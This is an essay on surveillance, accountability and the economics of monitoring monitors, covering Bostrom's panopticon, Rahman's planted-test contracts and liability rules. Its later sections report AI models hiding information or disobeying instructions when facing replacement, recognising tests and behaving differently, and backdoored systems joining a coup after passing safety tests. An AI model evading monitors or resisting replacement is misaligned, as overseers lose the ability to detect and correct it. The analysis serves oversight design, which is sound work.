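He also gives a case in which watching an official made a difference. In 2005 New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in a lift. Detective Christopher Perino later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. But Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player, and he said that Perino had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and Perino faced perjury charges. The recording had these effects because Crespo had a lawyer who could take it to court, and because lying under oath is a crime.

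*In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's reply to Schneier, argues that free societies have always had to deal with unequal power, and do so by setting elites against each other, as when unions oppose management or regulators oppose tycoons. Citizens can raise what he calls their common "Schneier exponent" by joining organisations that act for them. He also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to need watching, since elites would probably write the definition and exploit its exceptions.

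Brin compares an open society to a restaurant, where diners who eavesdrop risk being noticed. If paper screens separated the tables, people could listen through them unnoticed. A chatbot user is similarly unable to see who is reading the conversation. Letting everyone read everyone's conversations would be a terrible solution, but a provider could open its reviewers to scrutiny without exposing users any further. It could show users when a reviewer had opened their conversations and let an outside body examine a sample of the reviewers' decisions.

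Brin's reply has merit, but it relies on unions, regulators and courts to act on information. Schneier could accept most of it, though the two still disagree about whether ordinary people should have to be as visible as officials.

### Watching from below

Mann, an engineer who builds wearable computers, and his colleagues Nolan and Wellman tried a remedy that requires no permission from the authorities. They call it sousveillance, from the French for "below" and "watch", because ordinary people observe those in authority. Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a driver they had stopped. The video led to a trial in state court, where the jury convicted none of the officers. A federal jury convicted two of them in 1993. Both juries could see the beating, so the video alone did not determine the verdicts.

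In 2001 the researchers staged five performances in the shopping district of a large Canadian city. Performers wore cameras and projected images of passers-by onto the pavement, then took similar equipment into shops. Passers-by mostly did not mind, but shop staff often objected, and they objected more strongly in places with more surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery shops. Some staff also gave false explanations of the dark domes on their ceilings, saying they were temperature sensors or light fittings.

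In the sousveillance performances by Mann and colleagues, staff were more tolerant if the performer did not seem to be in control. They resisted a performer who refused to stop taking pictures, but resisted less if the performer's employer supposedly required the pictures. If the camera seemed impossible to remove, they usually accepted it. The staff made similar excuses for their own cameras. Clerks referred the performers to managers, managers to head office, and head office to the insurers. The researchers could not identify anyone responsible for the cameras.

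These performances, which Mann designed and performed with his students, were partly street theatre. The researchers do not report how many employees objected or compare matched groups of shops, so the results illustrate how staff may react but do not establish how often they react that way. Mann and colleagues also worry that everyone recording everyone else may only strengthen those who already have power, by making constant recording seem normal and producing more data for them to use.

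### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

These writers all treat the watcher's power as a danger to be limited. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether civilisation might one day need far more surveillance to survive. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

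His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The argument for surveillance then goes roughly as follows:

1. The method would eventually become known, because even if one country kept it secret, scientists elsewhere would rediscover it.
2. Nobody could remove the materials from circulation.
3. A few people would use the bomb even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.
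4. Threats of punishment would not stop these people, so the state would have to catch them while they were still preparing.
5. It could do this reliably only by watching everyone.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag has cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can watch, listen, speak to the wearer, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output.

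*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's figure of one in a million, for which he offers no measurement. It weakens his overall argument less, because even a handful of such people would be too many if a technology let one person kill billions. The argument depends more on whether such a technology will ever exist. Bostrom considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it won't.

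He acknowledges that the system could be abused. It might protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and people who felt constantly on the record might become bland and cautious. Even if the system were built in advance and left mostly unused, someone could later switch it on for "turnkey totalitarianism".

In the system Bostrom imagines, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces, while both AI and human overseers watch the monitoring officers. Bostrom also suggests a "structured transparency" in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. In a footnote, he imagines sending suspicious footage, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens. The authorities would get the full version only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation.

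These safeguards would make casual abuse harder, but Bostrom does not say whom the overseers would answer to. If the same government appointed the officers and their overseers, it could tell both to look for dissidents. The random citizens would be a better check because the government would not choose them. However, they would see only what the software sent them, and a frightened public might approve almost anything. Bostrom expects that after bombs had destroyed several cities, many people would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people to stop one real plotter.

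Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for more surveillance, but he leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against and does not conclude that anyone should build the system. Critics have sometimes missed this. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay criticising Bostrom, its author admitted to having been "a little sloppy" in describing his position. Bostrom also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring scientists in laboratories that handle dangerous biological material.

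### When a ruler no longer needs people

Bostrom's monitoring stations would employ large numbers of officers, and some of them might refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Someone who wants to seize power has usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might seize power without them, even in an established democracy.

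They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots, for example, could pass their safety tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to AI systems far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and use them to gain power gradually.

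To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one independent provider.

Their argument is a forecast that depends on AI systems becoming capable and reliable enough to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. It also conflicts with Bostrom's argument. He worries that too many people will have the power to destroy, which favours a strong central monitor. Their worry that too few people will control the most powerful systems favours dividing control instead. Someone who takes both dangers seriously could support intensive monitoring of a few dangerous activities,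 with control over the monitors divided among institutions that do not report to the same authority. Emergency responses would then be slower than Bostrom wants.

### Five conditions for unaccountable power

These arguments suggest that monitoring concentrates power without accountability when five conditions hold together:

1. **Exclusive sight.** Only the monitor can see what the monitored parties do, and they cannot see what it does.
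2. **Discretion.** The monitor can do what it likes with what it learns.
3. **No forum.** No court, regulator or other body has a right to the facts.
4. **No consequence.** The monitor loses nothing if it misuses its position.
5. **No exit.** The people it watches cannot leave at a reasonable cost.

Bentham's blinds create the first condition, and Pettit's master has the second. Crespo escaped the third by getting his recording into court. The first Rodney King trial, however, shows that a forum may have the facts and still impose no consequences. Bostrom's tag, which people cannot freely remove, illustrates the fifth.

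Suppose a university requires all students to use an AI tutor, and only its conduct office can read their conversations. The office can suspend anyone for "concerning use" and reports to nobody. A student tells the tutor that the head of the office is incompetent, and the head reads this and suspends her.

If the university ended exclusive sight by giving students a log of who had opened their conversations, the student would learn that the head had read her complaint just before suspending her. She could tell other students or a newspaper, but she would still be suspended. A rule limiting suspensions to threats and cheating would reduce the office's discretion. To suspend her, the head would have to break the rule or pretend her complaint was a threat, which would be easy if nobody could check.

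An appeals panel with a right to the conversation and the log could question the head and discover the pretence. But if the panel could only make recommendations, she would still depend on the office's willingness to follow them. If it could also reinstate her and discipline the head, the head would have something to lose. Without the right to see the records, the panel would seldom know when to use its power to punish. A panel with both that right and that power would create the kind of accountability that Bovens describes.

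If students could do the same work without the tutor, she would have an exit. She could avoid the office in future, and if enough students left, the university might have to ask why. But leaving would not overturn her suspension or help students who stayed. It would also let a student who was planning violence avoid the monitor. Users of commercial chatbots can often switch to another provider, but they cannot take back a conversation that the first provider has given to the police.

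How much each change would help depends on who could reverse it. If the office could delete the log, rewrite the rule or dismiss the panel, students would still have to hope that it chose not to. By Pettit's standard, the office would still dominate them even if it never suspended anyone unfairly again.

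## Economic models of getting monitors to look and to tell the truth

An appeals panel with power over a monitor, like any auditor or reviewer, is useful only if it reads the records and reports honestly what it finds. A monitor is also an agent who may find the work tedious or gain from keeping quiet, so economists ask what a principal would have to pay to get the work done properly. The numbers in their models are only illustrations, but the models show which factors matter and when a payment scheme fails.

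### Why a signal of effort is worth paying for

Moral hazard arises when a principal cannot see how hard an agent works and the agent would rather work less. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort makes a machine run longer on average, although luck matters too. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage, 1/4 in the example, on condition that he worked at the agreed effort of 1.

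If the employer sees only how long the machine ran, a fixed wage gives the worker no reason to work. Her best option is to pay him (x/2 + 1/4)², where x is the running time. He then gets only 1/16 if the machine fails at once, so he bears the risk of bad luck, which he dislikes. She also gets less work, because his effort falls to 1/2.

Holmström derives a general rule for such contracts. If the principal does not mind risk, the best payment s for each result satisfies

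1/U′(s) = λ + μ(fₐ/f)

Here U′(s) is how much the agent values a little more pay, and λ and μ are constants, with μ above zero. The ratio fₐ/f measures how much more likely a little more effort would make that result. Pay should therefore be higher after results that suggest more effort. If the principal can observe something else that gives information about effort, she can include it in the ratio so that the agent's pay depends less on luck. Holmström proves that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

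This matters for monitors because the harm they look for is usually rare. Suppose a company hires a contractor to review an AI agent's logs. If a year passes without an accident, the company learns little about how carefully the contractor read the logs. It will learn more by having someone else reread one closed case in a hundred, although the comparison will be noisy.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes Holmström's result as widely believed to be the most robust in the study of moral hazard, but the result has limits. It shows that a free signal has some value, but that value may not exceed the cost of getting the signal. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gain from a more precise signal falls towards zero as the agency problem weakens. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that monitoring an agent's actions brings no gain if the agent is indifferent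 to risk, because the agent can then bear the full consequences of the work, though few log reviewers could do that if a missed warning led to a death.

Rewarding a single measure can also distort the work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes moving from narrow models of performance pay to models of employees with several tasks, whose firms rely heavily on incentives other than money. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each conversation closed will close more of them and probably spend less time on the difficult ones.

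### Paying the monitor what is left over

In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor in a team whose members share what they produce. Suppose a worker in a two-person firm would accept no less than $6 to work an extra hour, and that hour would add $10 to the firm's profits. The hour is worth working, but the worker would receive only half of the $10 and so doesn't work it. A monitor who can see who is working could fix this, but may also prefer not to make the effort.

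Alchian and Demsetz proposed giving the monitor whatever remains after everyone else has been paid, so that a monitor who lets the workers idle loses money. In a draft of *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2010) points out a flaw in this proposal. If wages depend on the monitor's report, every wage reduces what the monitor keeps, so once the work is done, the monitor gains by reporting that the workers were idle.

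The proposal suits AI even less well. An evaluator that received a share of a developer's profits would have good reason to catch waste, but the harms that matter most fall on outsiders and may never reduce those profits. The evaluator would also lose money if it delayed a product.

### Outbidding a bribe

A monitor may look carefully and then sell its silence. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986), Tirole argues that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and how much they tell their superiors.

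A simple version shows how much the principal must pay to prevent this:

1. The monitor has found a fact, and hiding it is worth S to the agent.
2. The agent will therefore pay up to S for silence.
3. Bribes are awkward to pay and to spend, so only a fraction k of the money is of use to the monitor.
4. The most that silence can bring the monitor is kS, so the reward for reporting must be at least kS.

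If S is 100 and k is 0.5, the reward must be at least 50. If the reward were 40, the agent could pay 90, of which 45 would reach the monitor, and both would gain from hiding the fact. If the reward were 50, the agent would have to pay the whole 100 to match it.

The formula implies that harsher penalties for misconduct require larger rewards. If a new fine raises S from 100 to 1,000, the reward must rise from 50 to 500, or the fine will mainly make silence more valuable. The principal can instead reduce k, for instance by forbidding auditors to take other work from the companies they audit. An AI developer can offer an auditor next year's contract instead of a cash bribe. This is legal and worth nearly its full value to the auditor, so k is close to 1.

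The fixed fraction k is a simplification. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), it comes from Tirole's later model, from 1992. In his 1986 model, the supervisor dislikes risk, so the principal must balance the reward for reporting against the supervisor's wish for a steady income. The 2004 paper traces the cost of bribery to this balance and finds that the cost varies with the stakes. A principal who measured k in small cases could therefore get it wrong in large ones.

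The reward is also based on the assumption that the monitor can hide evidence but not invent it. If reports need no proof, a reward of 50 gives the monitor a reason to accuse innocent people, or to threaten to do so unless they pay.

An agent can also pay the monitor beforehand not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore such bribes if looking costs little and is likely to turn something up. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose looking costs the monitor c and finds the fact with probability p. An agent with something to hide will pay up to pS to prevent the search, and kpS of that reaches the monitor. For the monitor to prefer looking to taking the bribe, the reward must be at least kS + c/p. If kS is 50 and c is 1, the reward rises from 50 to 52 when p is 0.5, but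 to 150 when p is 0.01.

The principal could also make the bribe harder to negotiate by randomizing the monitor's reward, so that the agent is unsure what the monitor stands to gain by reporting. *Making Collusion Hard* studies this approach. Suppose S is 100 and k is 0.5, and the monitor's reward is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 50, known only to the monitor. The agent's best bribe costs 50 and is worth 25 to the monitor, who refuses it half the time, so the agent gains 25 on average. With a fixed reward of 25, the same as the random average, that bribe would always succeed and the agent would gain 50, twice as much.

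### Rahman's trick question

Tirole's reward works when a report comes with evidence, but often only the monitor knows whether anyone looked and what there was to see. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract for such cases that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring.

In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can report that result every night without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

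Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob faces what Rahman calls a "trick question", because Ann already knows the answer and Bob can find it only by counting.

To see how much she must pay, let c be the cost to Bob of counting and q the share of nights on which Ann takes money. She pays B for correctly reporting a mismatch and A for correctly reporting a match. Bob's average gain depends on what he does:

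| Bob's behaviour | Average gain per night |
|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | qB + (1 − q)A − c |
| Doesn't count, always reports a match | (1 − q)A |
| Doesn't count, always reports a mismatch | qB |

Counting is at least as good as always reporting a match if B is at least c/q, and at least as good as always reporting a mismatch if A is at least c/(1 − q). If counting costs 1 and Ann takes money on 5% of nights, B must be at least 20 and A at least about 1.05. Rahman derives the same payments in a model where Robinson monitors a worker, Friday, whom the principal sometimes secretly tells to shirk.

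As q shrinks, B grows without limit. It is 100 if Ann takes money on 1% of nights and 1,000 if she takes it on 0.1%. Her average wage bill doesn't change, because Bob earns the larger bonus less often. At the minimum payments, he gets 2 a night on average whatever q is, and half of that covers his effort. So Ann can make the planted thefts as rare as she likes, as long as she can afford the occasional huge payment and Bob believes she will make it. If she can never pay more than 50, she must take money on at least 2% of nights.

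Bob's incentive depends on the difference between his pay for a right answer and his pay for a wrong one, so Ann could instead fine him 20 for missing a planted theft. The fine wouldn't work if Bob had only 10 to lose. The bonus must also rise if careful work sometimes misses the problem. If counting revealed only half of the planted thefts, B would have to be 40.

Many organisations already use schemes like this. Rahman cites airport security, where supervisors superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, and retailers who hire "mystery shoppers" to pose as customers. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, employers slip in images whose quality they already know. An earlier draft, Rahman (2009), also mentions police who send young drinkers into bars to check whether staff ask for identification.

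Rahman argues that Ann doesn't need a second person to check whether Bob is cheating in some cleverer way, or a third to check the second. If Bob's shortcut produces wrong answers, her planted thefts will expose it and she can make it cost him money. If it produces exactly the same answers as counting in every situation, it catches thieves just as well and she has no reason to care. This argument removes the need for an endless chain of checkers as long as Bob has a finite number of options.

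### When the scheme fails

Bob must not know when Ann has taken the money. In Rahman's other example, Friday could tell Robinson the principal's instructions to him, and then neither would need to make any effort. Rahman shows that different payments can give Friday a reason not to share his instructions for free, but with only these two involved, nothing stops Robinson from buying them. Rahman considers collusion a general problem with contracts and does not address most of it.

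Some misconduct also looks exactly like good behaviour to the monitor. In Rahman's example, Friday can play solitaire in a way that Robinson cannot distinguish from work. No payment based on Robinson's reports will keep Friday working if he likes solitaire at least as much as work. Similarly, paying a reviewer more to read an AI agent's messages will not reveal an action that leaves no trace in them.

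Ann's contract also pays Bob nothing for discovering a real theft, because when she hasn't taken the money herself, she pays him only for reporting a match. Real thefts never happen in Rahman's model, because the workers' own pay gives them reason to obey. In a real restaurant, Bob would usually still report the theft, since he cannot tell it from one of Ann's, but he would lose a night's wage for it. Ann should therefore investigate reports she did not expect and pay for those that turn out to be true.

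Bob also has to trust Ann, because after he reports a mismatch, she could deny taking the money and withhold his bonus. Rahman avoids this by assuming that the principal's secret instructions can be verified afterwards. An AI company that tests its reviewers could meet this condition by giving an outside party a sealed list of the planted cases before the tests begin.

### Protecting the monitor by blurring its reports

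Bob risks only his wages, but a nurse who reports a surgeon, or an employee who reports an AI developer's broken safety promise, may lose their career. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a principal who relies on reports from a monitor against whom the agent can retaliate.

If investigations happen whenever the monitor complains and never otherwise, the agent can infer from any investigation that the monitor complained. He can then keep the monitor silent by threatening severe retaliation if an investigation occurs. Because the monitor stays silent, no investigation follows, and the agent never has to carry out the threat.

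The principal can make the agent's threat harder to maintain by sometimes investigating agents whom nobody has reported. An investigation is then weaker evidence of a complaint, and the monitor can plausibly deny having made one. The agent will also face some investigations even if his threat keeps the monitor silent, and he will have to retaliate each time to keep the threat credible.

In an illustrative example, Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that corruption is worth 5 to the agent and that an investigation costs a corrupt agent 10. Their formulas then imply that the principal should investigate half of the agents reported as corrupt and about 5% of those reported as honest. A corrupt agent who lets the monitor speak has a one-half chance of losing 10, which cancels his gain. To silence the monitor, he would have to threaten retaliation that costs him about 87 to carry out. He would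 then have a 5% chance of losing both that and the 10, or about 5 on average, so he gains nothing from corruption either way.

Investigating every reported agent would be worse in this example, because the principal could keep the monitor's cover equally good only by also doubling the investigations of agents reported as honest.

A government might struggle to defend ignoring half the complaints it receives. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness when the monitor reports. The monitor would privately choose whether to complain. Complaining would raise an alarm 50% of the time, and not complaining would raise one 5% of the time. The system would record only the alarm, and the principal would act on every one. Nobody could tell what a particular monitor had chosen, but the principal could still work out how many had complained. If 14% of cases raised an alarm, then about 20%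 of the monitors chose to complain, because (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.5 − 0.05) = 0.2.

They also show how to interpret silence, which may mean either that nothing is wrong or that the monitors are afraid. They advise first giving monitors enough cover that some complain, then increasing both rates of investigation in the same proportion. In their model, this keeps the monitors' cover constant, so a change in complaints as the rates rise reflects a change in agents' behavior.

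A British case fits the theory. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after a complaint. It then began to examine a number of companies each year without waiting for one. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. An investigation no longer implied that someone had complained, so a company's own auditor, once the obvious suspect, could complain with less risk of being identified. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, and complaints may have risen simply because the more active panel became better known.

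If being investigated hurts honest agents, more random investigations make honesty less attractive and can even increase corruption. Concealing monitors' reports more effectively also helps malicious monitors, who want an innocent agent investigated. These harms make blurring much more suitable for monitoring AI companies than for monitoring users. A regulator could inspect developers at random so that an employee or outside evaluator could complain safely. But the police should not visit random chatbot users to disguise which ones a reviewer had reported.

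### When the monitor is an AI system

All of these schemes depend on the monitor wanting something the principal can give or take away. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this holds for AI. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their programmers tell them to and don't necessarily care about money. A bonus of 20 would not motivate a model that has no use for it. Developers could try to build models that value their own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest the bonus was supposed to overcome. The threat of shutdown could deter a model that valued its freedom, but such a model might also resist being shut down.

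Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motives, but a customer service agent that misstates a company's refund policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence. Similarly, rewarding a monitor will not help it notice problems it cannot recognise.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about the theory. They consider systems in which one language model divides a task among others and combines their answers. The supervising model cannot see everything the others have read, because each model can process only a limited amount of text at once. It also cannot reliably tell from their internal calculations why they acted as they did. The paper also cites experiments in which models hid information or disobeyed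 instructions, for example when they faced replacement. A model that secretly works against its principal would then be a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well until it has gained trust would be a case of adverse selection, in which an agent conceals what it is like before the principal takes it on.

Rauba and colleagues respond to the objection that real agents are not as rational as economic theory assumes. They argue that the assumption may suit models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. But a model trained on one objective may not pursue it consistently in new situations, and it may not respond to a reward offered later. They concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a model would be, and suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of agreement. This identifies when the principal starts to rely on the model, but not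 what the model has accepted or stands to lose.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people and AI systems differ in where their goals come from. Human agents bring their own values to a job, while an AI system has only the objectives people program into it, which they cannot specify completely. A gap in information can cause failure even when the objective is right. On this view, principal-agent theory's account of hidden information applies to AI monitors, but its remedy of paying agents to overcome their own interests does not.

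LaCroix probably draws this line too sharply, given the experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite. But the disagreement matters little for choosing a payment scheme, because nobody has shown that a model will check more carefully if paid, whether it has no goals of its own or has acquired unintended ones.

Rahman's formula may still be useful in training, where a developer does control the rewards. Suppose 5% of the training cases contain planted misconduct, and a monitoring model loses one point for each careful check because the computing time is expensive. As in Bob's case, catching planted misconduct must then earn at least 20 points, or training will favour a model that approves everything without a careful check. This shapes the model's habits before anyone uses it, but the model may not keep them when it meets misconduct unlike the planted kind.

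Planted cases also have to look real. Rauba and colleagues note evidence that models try to work out whether they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A monitor that recognised the tests could pass them all while missing every real case, as Bob could if Ann always took the same banknote.

The formula kS for collusion applies when the agent has to buy the monitor's silence. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may overlook the same things without any exchange, so the principal has no bribe to outbid. The company would do better to use a different kind of monitor. Kolt warns that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that people who trust them may rely more heavily on the whole system, so a failure would do more damage. He also argues that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent them, though a monitor that can block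 an action can prevent them.

### Putting the incentive on whoever deploys the monitor

The company that deploys an AI monitor determines how good it will be by choosing the model, how much of each conversation it reads and how many of its alarms a person follows up. Each improvement costs money, and companies respond to financial incentives. So the cost c in Rahman's formula still exists, but the company bears it rather than the model.

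Suppose a careful check costs a provider one cent per conversation, and a regulator secretly plants one dangerous conversation in every 100,000. The check is worth its cost only if the fine for each missed planted conversation is at least $0.01/0.00001, or $1,000. If the check catches only 80% of the planted conversations and the provider would catch none without it, the fine must be at least $1,250. At that fine, a provider with ten million conversations a day would face 100 planted ones and owe $125,000 a day if it missed them all.

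The provider could avoid these fines by flagging every conversation, so the regulator also needs a penalty for false alarms. By Rahman's formula, a penalty of about one cent for each ordinary conversation wrongly flagged would be enough to make checking worthwhile. But that amount accounts only for the provider's incentive to look. The penalty should also reflect the harm to people whom the police question because of a false alarm, which is far more than a cent per person.

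LaCroix points out that an AI system has many principals, whose interests can conflict, so whoever designs the rewards decides whose interests count. A provider that designs them alone may reward its reviewers for avoiding bad publicity, and they may neglect threats that no outsider would connect to the company.

Outside tests reduce this problem only for the kinds of harm that the testers think to plant. For other harms, the provider's incentive depends on how much it would lose if one occurred. If the law makes it pay only for harms it knew about, the provider can reduce both its monitoring costs and its liability by buying a worse monitor.

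## Economic models of holding people liable for what they know

A provider may prefer not to monitor its systems even when its liability doesn't depend on what it knew. If it must pay for every harm the authorities trace to it, its own records can increase what it owes by helping them trace more.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem in companies that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes, meaning that they must pay no matter how careful they were. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains that monitoring has two opposing effects. It deters some employees, who fear getting caught, but it also makes the authorities more likely to detect the crimes that still happen, which the company must then pay for.

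### When looking costs more than it saves

Suppose a company's employees commit 10 wrongs a year, the authorities detect 10% of them, and the company pays a penalty of L for each one detected. The company can expect to pay 10 × 0.1 × L, or L, a year. If it monitors its employees, they commit only 6 wrongs, but the authorities detect 30% of them, partly by obtaining the company's files. It can then expect to pay 6 × 0.3 × L, or 1.8L, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring would prevent four wrongs a year, but the company is at least 0.8L better off without it.

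Raising the penalty L doesn't help, because doubling it also doubles what the company saves by not monitoring. Whether monitoring reduces the company's expected penalties depends on how much it increases detection compared with how many wrongs it prevents. With 6 wrongs remaining, monitoring would reduce those penalties only if the authorities detected fewer than one in six of the remaining wrongs.

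Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls to guard against fraud. This deters some brokers, but prosecutors can demand the recordings. In one real case, the US government used a securities firm's trading records to identify possible illegal trading by an employee, and later found evidence against the firm in its documents and taped calls. An AI developer that logs everything its agents do, or tests a model for dangerous abilities, creates the same kind of evidence against itself.

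The example depends on outsiders missing nine wrongs in ten without the company's help. If they detected every wrong, the company would pay 10L without monitoring and 6L with it, so monitoring would save up to 4L. The incentive not to monitor is therefore strongest for harms that outsiders rarely connect to an AI system, such as a fraud that a chatbot helped write. The police will always know about a shooting, but they may not learn that the killer discussed it with a chatbot unless the provider kept the conversation.

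Providers also differ from the companies in this model because a provider's users are not its employees. The model applies more directly to a company that runs its own AI agents and must pay for the damage they do. But an agent has no wages to lose, so monitoring reduces harm only if the company corrects or blocks the agent.

### Rules that reward ignorance

The incentive is even stronger when liability depends on knowledge. Suppose ten users of a chatbot are each about to cause a harm. If the provider scanned conversations, it would spot five of them, stop four and fail to stop one. Leaving aside the cost of scanning, three possible rules would have these results:

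| Rule | Provider pays if it doesn't scan | Provider pays if it scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for harms it knew were coming | 0 | 1L |
| Pay for every harm | 10L | 6L |
| Pay for every harm, but only if it didn't scan | 10L | 0 |

If the provider is liable only for what it knew, it does best by never scanning, and four preventable harms occur. If it is liable for everything, scanning is worth up to 4L. A rule that penalises only a failure to scan gives the provider the strongest reason to scan but no reason to use the results, because once it has scanned, it pays nothing whether or not it stops the four users. The rule therefore also has to require the provider to act on what it finds.

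Courts could instead treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge, as knowledge. This would discourage a manager from telling reviewers to stop reading conversations. But a provider can also limit what it learns by buying a cheap classifier, or by setting the alarm threshold so high that few conversations reach a person, and it can explain either choice as a way to save money or protect privacy. Secretly planted test conversations would help, since they measure how much a monitor misses without anyone having to prove why.

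Ignorance can also be useful within a company. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, consider a rule that makes a firm criminally liable only if senior managers were involved. They argue that it would discourage the firm from monitoring ordinary employees and encourage executives to avoid learning about misconduct. Under such a rule, an AI provider's executives would have reason to prefer that reviewers not bring them difficult cases.

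Factors other than liability also affect how much a provider monitors its systems. OpenAI scans conversations and refers some users to the police, and a company may do this to avoid bad publicity, to keep fraudsters off its service or because its staff want to prevent deaths. The models can show whether a liability rule would increase or decrease monitoring, but not by how much.

### Lower penalties for those who look

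One remedy is to reduce the penalty for companies that monitor and report what they find. If the penalty in the first example fell to 0.4L for such a company, it would expect to pay 6 × 0.3 × 0.4L, or 0.72L. That is 0.28L less than it would pay if it didn't monitor, so it would monitor if monitoring cost less than 0.28L. A small discount would not be enough, because even if monitoring were free, the penalty would have to fall by more than 44% for monitoring to save the company money.

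The discount must also make it worthwhile for the company to report a wrong it has found. By then it is too late to deter that wrong, and the company pays 0.4L for certain if it reports. If it keeps quiet, it pays the full L only if the authorities find out. It will therefore report only if it thinks they have at least a 40% chance of finding out.

Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company that fulfils its duty to monitor should still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, and that a company that does not should pay considerably more. If companies that monitored paid nothing, their prices would not reflect the harm they still caused, and they would sell too much of a dangerous product. They would also have less reason to take precautions that a court cannot easily assess, such as changing a bonus scheme that rewards cheating.

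In one example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, and the authorities detect half of the wrongs. If each wrong causes harm h, a company that monitors and reports should pay 2h for each detected wrong, so that on average it pays h for each wrong committed. A company that does neither should pay at least 3h plus the cost of monitoring, so that it gains nothing by avoiding that cost.

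A duty to monitor also deals with companies that only pretend to monitor. In the first example, if employees wrongly believed that the company was monitoring them, they would commit 6 wrongs and the authorities would detect 10%. The company could expect to pay only 0.6L, less than if it monitored or openly did nothing. Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees who understand this will not believe the company's announcements. If the company faces a much larger penalty for failing to monitor, employees have reason to believe it. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since they cannot see whether anyone reads what a provider's software flags.

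The discount can depend on several duties, and each is difficult to enforce:

- **Monitoring.** A court has to decide whether the company looked hard enough, for example by asking whether one more check would have prevented more harm than it cost. If it sets the standard too low, companies will look too little. If it sets the standard too high, or companies fear that it will misjudge them, they may look too much. For a chatbot provider, looking too much means reading more private conversations.
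- **Reporting.** If only companies that report a wrong get the full discount, they may spend too much trying to find it before the government does. If a company that looked properly and found nothing also gets the full discount, others can hide what they found and claim the same.
- **Cooperation.** US sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, require a company to accept responsibility, which usually means pleading guilty, before it gets credit for reporting or cooperating. Because it must also report promptly, it may have to admit to a crime before it knows whether one took place.

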